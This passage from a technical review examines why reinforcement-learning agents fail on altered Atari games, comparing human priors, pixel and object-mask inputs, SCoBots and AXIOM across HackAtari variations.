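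People don't depend on the score in this way. A player who sees ladders and a small kangaroo at the top of the screen has a good idea of where to go before earning any points. PPO's scores of zero in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong show that it had not learned the goal a person would assume, but they are not evidence that it misread the screen.

Rare reward can't explain the 2024 results for the other seven variations. PPO agents trained on the changed game reached at least 90% of PPO's score on the original, and three times that score in Frostbite. Agents trained on the original scored lower on all seven, so the problem was transfer. The retraining control shows this even without the human scores. People's scores also rose in all of these variations except one-armed Boxing, so the other six changes are easy to adjust to for a player with ordinary human knowledge.

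### What people know before they start

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much that knowledge helps people play. They use "prior" to mean a belief a player holds before the game begins, such as that ladders are for climbing. They reversed the method of the Atari tests by taking a game that people find easy and changing its appearance so that such beliefs no longer helped, while keeping the structure, the reward and the shortest route the same.

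In a first demonstration, 40 people finished a small platform game in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another 40 played it with new textures that hid what the objects were, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A learning agent took about 4 million actions on either version. This agent generated its own reward for exploring, and was used because A3C was too slow to finish the game. The change of textures made no difference to the agent because it had no knowledge of objects such as ladders and princesses.

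The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. Each version had 120 new players, who were not told the goal and had at most 30 minutes.

| Version of the game | Average time, minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
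| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with lookalike empty space, but every platform and ladder also looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of this visual knowledge is useless | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what particular objects mean helped people, but the more general expectations helped more. People did worst when they could no longer assume that things that stand out are worth visiting, or that things that look alike behave alike. In the last version, their movements became almost random, and many said they could win only by memorising the game. A large number gave up before finishing, even though Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, so the average of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty.

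The altered pictures might also have been harder for any player to process, so Dubey and colleagues trained their exploring agent on simplified versions of the same changes. It learned as fast as before when they hid the objects' meaning, the objects themselves or the difference between platforms and empty space. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and so benefits when identical objects look identical. The averages cover only five successful runs, so they could hide a higher failure rate in some versions.

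New textures hardly affected Dubey and colleagues' agent, which learned each version of the game from the beginning. Atari agents do worse with new colours in zero-shot tests because they have already trained for millions of frames with one set of colours. The new colours violate what the agents have learned to expect, much as a coin that kills the player violates a person's expectations.

This weakens the inference that a change that is no harder for people is also no harder for an agent. A red paddle still fits a person's expectations, because a short bar that moves with the controls is obviously the paddle. Hidden ladders and decoy objects violate those expectations, so people struggle with the game, while an untrained agent learns it as easily as before. The difficulty of a change depends on what the player has learned to expect, so human scores aren't a neutral measure of it. Dubey,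 Agrawal and colleagues also conclude in *Human-level but not human-like* that deep reinforcement learning agents don't use visual information the way people do.

A narrower version of the simplification argument still holds. If an agent fails on a changed game that people find no harder than the original, the failure shows that the agent lacks something people rely on. This may be the ability to recognise an object in a new colour or, as in Kangaroo, a guess about the goal. Identifying a shortcut also requires agents trained on the variation, and preferably a change that affects only one cue. Black cars in Freeway meet these conditions fairly well, because neither people nor newly trained PPO agents had trouble with them.

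People also have an advantage during the test. A person whose character dies can try something else on the next life, while the agent's weights stay fixed. In Dubey and colleagues' experiments, people took longer when the researchers turned the whole screen by 90 degrees or reversed the arrow keys, but they learned as they played and still finished in about three minutes on average, compared with 1.8 minutes for the original game. Researchers could come closer to a zero-shot test by comparing the agent with people's first life on a variation, or closer to what people did by letting the agent train during the test.

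People's expectations can mislead them, just as an agent's can. Dubey and colleagues built a small game with a visible princess and several rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 people assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

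## Inputs that show objects instead of raw pixels

People see a new game as a set of objects before they know its rules, but an agent trained on pixels has to learn from reward alone which patches of brightness belong together. Researchers can instead find the objects first and give the agent only those. If agents fail on recoloured games because they no longer detect an object, this should prevent the failure. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues tested the idea with OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), which blanks out everything on the screen except the objects.

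### Six versions of one frame

To find the objects, they used OCAtari, a program that describes each object in an Atari game by its type, position, size and colour. In one Pong frame, for example, Delfosse and colleagues show it listing a ball at position (76, 78), 2 pixels wide and 4 high, and two paddles, each 4 wide and 15 high. The study compared six inputs, which would treat that frame as follows:

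| Input | What the network receives | What a new colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The whole court in grey | The object's brightness and its contrast with the court |
| Object masks | Three rectangles cut from the grey picture, on a blank background | The brightness inside a rectangle |
| Binary masks | Three white rectangles | Nothing |
| Class masks | Three rectangles, with a fixed shade for each type of object | Nothing |
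| Planes | A separate image for each type of object, with white rectangles | Nothing |
| Property list | Numbers such as positions and sizes, with no image | Nothing, unless the list includes colour |

"Nothing" applies only if OCAtari still finds the object and gives it the same label. The image inputs stack four frames as usual, while the property list covers two. Planes take up the most space because each type of object needs its own stack. Pong has a player, an opponent and a ball, so it would need 12 images instead of 4.

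Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues trained PPO with each input on the original versions of 12 games, using 40 million frames and three random seeds. They then tested the agents on HackAtari variations without retraining, playing ten games per seed. Because the algorithm and training length were the same throughout, comparing two inputs gives better evidence about appearance than comparing, say, DQN and IMPALA.

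On the original games, hiding the background usually did little harm. Agents given planes scored 380 in Breakout, compared with 290 for agents given pixels. In Ms. Pac-Man, they scored 7,188 compared with 3,174, even though the masks hide the walls of the maze. Agents given the property list did much worse in some games, scoring only 49 in Breakout.

### Removing appearance in steps

The next table shows each agent's score on the original game and then on a visual change, without sticky actions:

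| Change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Property list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player and blue opponent | 96.3 → −2.4 | 97.1 → 76.8 | 98.6 → 96.2 | 97.4 → 96.9 | 99.1 → 98.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 271 → 289 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.8 → 23.1 | 33.1 → 22.4 | 33.0 → 33.4 | 32.4 → 32.6 | 33.2 → 33.3 | 30.4 → 30.3 |
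| River Raid, colour set 2 | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 8,160 → 8,164 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Amidar, player becomes paint roller | 565 → 150 | 491 → 323 | 520 → 541 | 449 → 439 | 526 → 527 | 199 → 202 |
| Amidar, enemies become pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 449 → 526 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |

Across the first three columns, the input loses visual detail in two steps. Object masks remove the background, and binary masks then remove the objects' appearance. If a score recovers at one of these steps, that suggests the detail removed there caused the drop.

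In River Raid it recovers at the first step, which suggests that the river and its banks made the difference. In Freeway it recovers only at the second step, which suggests that the cars did.

The Boxing result is more surprising because the variation recolours only the two boxers, yet hiding the floor raised the score from −2 to 77. This fits the suspicion that the problem was the red boxer's contrast with the floor, since a rectangle of almost any shade appears as a light patch on a blank background. The remaining loss, from 97 to 77, presumably comes from the boxers' new brightness.

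That explanation doesn't work for Breakout, where most of the background is already black. Agents given object masks still kept 53% of their score with a red paddle and ball, compared with 18% for agents given pixels. With sticky actions the gap is smaller, at 46% and 24%. Hiding the border and the score display may have helped, or the agents from the three training runs with each input may have learned to rely on different cues by chance.

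### When the type of object matters

In Amidar with pigs, planes did worst of all, probably because they put each type of object on a separate image. If OCAtari doesn't label pigs as ordinary enemies, they appear on an image that was nearly always blank in training, and the image that normally shows enemies is empty. A binary mask would avoid this problem because it shows a pig as a white rectangle, like any other enemy. Planes lost nothing in the paint roller variation, so OCAtari presumably still labels the roller as the player.

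The paper doesn't explain the drop. A new type should also have received a new shade in the class masks, yet the scores of agents using those masks didn't fall. The property-list agents' score rose from 199 to 322, although the confidence interval for the second score runs from 64 to 718. In the companion study by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, however, the score of separately trained property-list agents fell from 357 to 25 when the pigs appeared.

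Leaving out object types can be worse. In Asterix, the player collects some objects and must avoid others, but binary masks show them all as white rectangles. In the companion study, agents given these masks scored 171 on the original game, slightly less than random play. Agents with planes scored 91,753, and ordinary PPO, trained for five times as long, scored 8,588. An input can therefore be unaffected by new colours because it leaves out information the player needs.

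### Changes in behaviour and layout

Masks did much less to protect agents when the game itself changed. This table also comes from the masking study, without sticky actions except in the second row:

| Change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Property list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, frozen opponent | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 8 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |
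| Pong, frozen opponent, sticky actions | 17 → −7 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 3 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −19 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 32 → 5 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 8,160 → 2,833 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 4,549 → 384 | 7,188 → 264 | 1,697 → 73 |

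In Pong, agents given the property list performed worst, although the list includes the ball's exact position. They lost every point against the frozen opponent. In the list, the ball's height and the opponent's height are two numbers that nearly always match, and nothing makes the ball's height easier for the network to use.

With object masks, agents kept 20 of their 21 points. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues attribute this to the convolutional network, which combines neighbouring parts of an image and so favours the ball, because the ball bounces off the agent's paddle. But pixel agents have such a network too, and they fell to −4, so the mask must contribute something. It may make the tiny ball easier to detect by removing the court behind it. That would weaken the original reason for the shortcut, that the opponent's paddle is easier to see than the ball.

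The ranking of the masks is less certain. With sticky actions, agents with planes scored 17 points and those with object masks 12, so the score of 20 depended partly on undisturbed timing. When the researchers removed the opponent from the masks, agents with each of the four kinds still won 21–0. Agents with class masks evidently didn't need to see the opponent, but they still used it as a cue when it was misleading, and their score dropped to 8 when it was visible and frozen.

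With stopped cars in Freeway, agents averaged at most 8 crossings with any input, and none with three of the inputs. The variation is playable, since C51 made 33 crossings from ordinary pixels. Exact car positions don't help an agent that has learned to wait for the cars to pass. With sticky actions, the average for planes rose from 8 crossings to 22, perhaps because a repeated step sometimes carried a waiting chicken past a stopped car.

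Masks made agents more vulnerable to the straight river. OCAtari counts the banks as background, so agents with masks never see them. They still scored about 8,000 on the original game, and Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn the river's course by playing. When the course changed, the masked agents lost about two thirds of their score, while pixel agents, which can see the banks, lost 15%. Some of the loss may come from objects that the edit leaves out of reach, but pixel agents faced the same difficulty.

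Agents scored far lower on Ms. Pac-Man's new maze with every type of input. Pixel input shows the walls, but agents using it still kept only 5% of their score. Agents using planes scored highest on the original maze and kept 4%.

### Object lists with a decision tree

The 2025 HackAtari study also tested SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), another kind of object-based agent. SCoBots turn a list of objects into relations, such as the distance between two objects, and then choose an action with a human-readable decision tree. Averaged over all the variations, their human-normalised score fell by 0.2, compared with 0.6 for planes, 0.7 for binary masks and 1.2 for pixel PPO.

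The comparison flatters SCoBots, because a weak player has little to lose:

| Change | Pixel PPO | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player | 99 → −1 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31 → 25 | 30 → 30 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 31 → 8 | 30 → 41 |
| Pong, frozen opponent | 18 → −15 | 16 → 17 |
| Amidar, enemies become pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 116 → 18 |
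| Frostbite, still ice | 301 → 9 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,620 → 90 |

In Breakout, SCoBots scored about a twentieth as much as PPO before the change, so they could have lost only about 20 points. But weak play only partly explains their small average drop. On the first five changes in the table, SCoBots scored higher than PPO after the change, and in two of those games they had done about as well as PPO before it.

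The SCoBots' success in Pong is surprising, because Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues first found the opponent shortcut in an agent with a readable decision tree. But a readable tree also makes the shortcut easy to fix, because a person who sees that it uses the opponent's height can remove the opponent from the list of objects and retrain the agent. If the SCoBots in the 2025 study were corrected this way, their score of 17 reflects human knowledge of Pong as well as the agent's learning.

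In Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, SCoBots failed as badly as the pixel agents. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues conclude that object-based inputs largely let agents handle visual changes but are not enough for most gameplay changes.

### How OCAtari finds the objects

If the object finder reads positions from the game's memory, a new colour can't affect them. The agent then never has to recognise a recoloured object, so its robustness to visual changes comes from the test set-up.

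OCAtari has two ways of finding objects. Its vision method searches the image for fixed colours in expected places. In Pong, for example, it separates the opponent's paddle from the score, which has the same colour, by looking only inside the court. Its memory method reads the console's 128 bytes of memory and converts them into positions. To find the relevant bytes, Delfosse and colleagues recorded games while the vision method tracked the objects, and looked for bytes that changed along with an object's position. They also altered bytes one at a time and watched what moved on the screen.

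Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues say they derived their masks with OCAtari, but not whether it found objects by colour or by reading the game's memory. It almost certainly read memory. A filter that looks for a white boxer would miss a red one and leave the player out of the binary masks and planes, and agents that could not see the player could hardly have scored 96 and 98.5 with those inputs. Colour detection would have worked only if someone had updated the filter for each variation, which would also have meant the agent no longer had to recognise the changed objects itself. Reading memory is also about 50 times faster, which matters over 40 million frames.

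SCoBots' scores with a red boxer, a red paddle and black cars matched their original scores to the nearest point, as we would expect if the colour changes had not altered their input.

The objection therefore holds for binary masks, class masks, planes and lists. Agents' near-perfect scores with these inputs on recoloured games are not evidence that they can recognise a familiar object in a new colour. In these experiments, people had already decided for each game what counts as an object and where the console stores it, although the paper presents masking as needing no game-specific preparation.

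The experiment is still useful as a control because it shows that PPO can play these games well when something else finds the objects. The pixel agents' failures on recoloured games therefore came from how they processed the image. Gamrian and Goldberg reached a similar conclusion in Breakout by translating the altered images back to their original appearance. Object masks are a partial test of recolouring, because they preserve each object's brightness, and agents given masks did lose points. The results for gameplay changes also remain valid, because reading objects from memory doesn't protect an agent against an opponent that behaves differently.

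Delfosse and colleagues' memory method also keeps track of objects that are flickering or hidden behind others, so a binary mask could show a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man that is missing from the screen at that moment. This extra information, rather than the removal of distractions, may explain some of the masks' advantage on the original games.

### Finding objects from the image

A stricter test would use an object finder that had learned from images of the original game and then had to cope with the recoloured one. This is difficult even without new colours. Delfosse and colleagues compared their memory method with two programs that learn to find objects without labelled examples, SPACE and SPOC. The measure was the F1 score:

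F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of reported objects that are actually there, and recall is the share of actual objects that the program reports. Over seven games, SPACE averaged 31.5%, SPOC 77.3% and the memory method 93.9%. In Boxing, SPOC reached only 70.5%. Masks built from SPOC's output would often miss a boxer or include something else, so an agent's score on a recoloured game would depend on how well the program finds objects as well as how well the agent plays.

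*AXIOM* describes a program that has to find the objects in the image. It represents each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and groups the pixels into "slots", one per object. Each slot has an average position, an average colour, a width and a height. AXIOM assigns each pixel to the slot that fits it best, and adds a slot when the existing ones fit badly.

It then decides what type of object each slot contains by comparing the slot's colour c and size e with the types it already knows:

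[c, e] ~ N(μⱼ, Σⱼ)

Here μⱼ is the typical colour and size of type j, and Σⱼ describes how much they vary. For each type, AXIOM learns what happens when its objects meet others, for instance that touching them brings a reward. Colour accounts for three of the five numbers in this comparison, so a recoloured obstacle can look like a new type, about which AXIOM has learned nothing.

Masks taken from memory avoid this recognition problem, which probably explains AXIOM's temporary drops in score after a colour change. Matching objects by shape alone prevented the drop only in some games. Where a reward and an obstacle differ only in colour, AXIOM can't use the two remaining numbers to tell them apart.

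AXIOM learns each game in 10,000 steps, a thousandth of the number the masking study's PPO agents used, but its games are much easier to divide into objects than Atari's. The researchers designed the ten games with single-colour sprites so that they could concentrate on how the program models movement and interaction. Many Atari sprites have several colours, and some objects are only a few pixels wide, so grouping pixels by colour could split one character into several objects or miss a ball.
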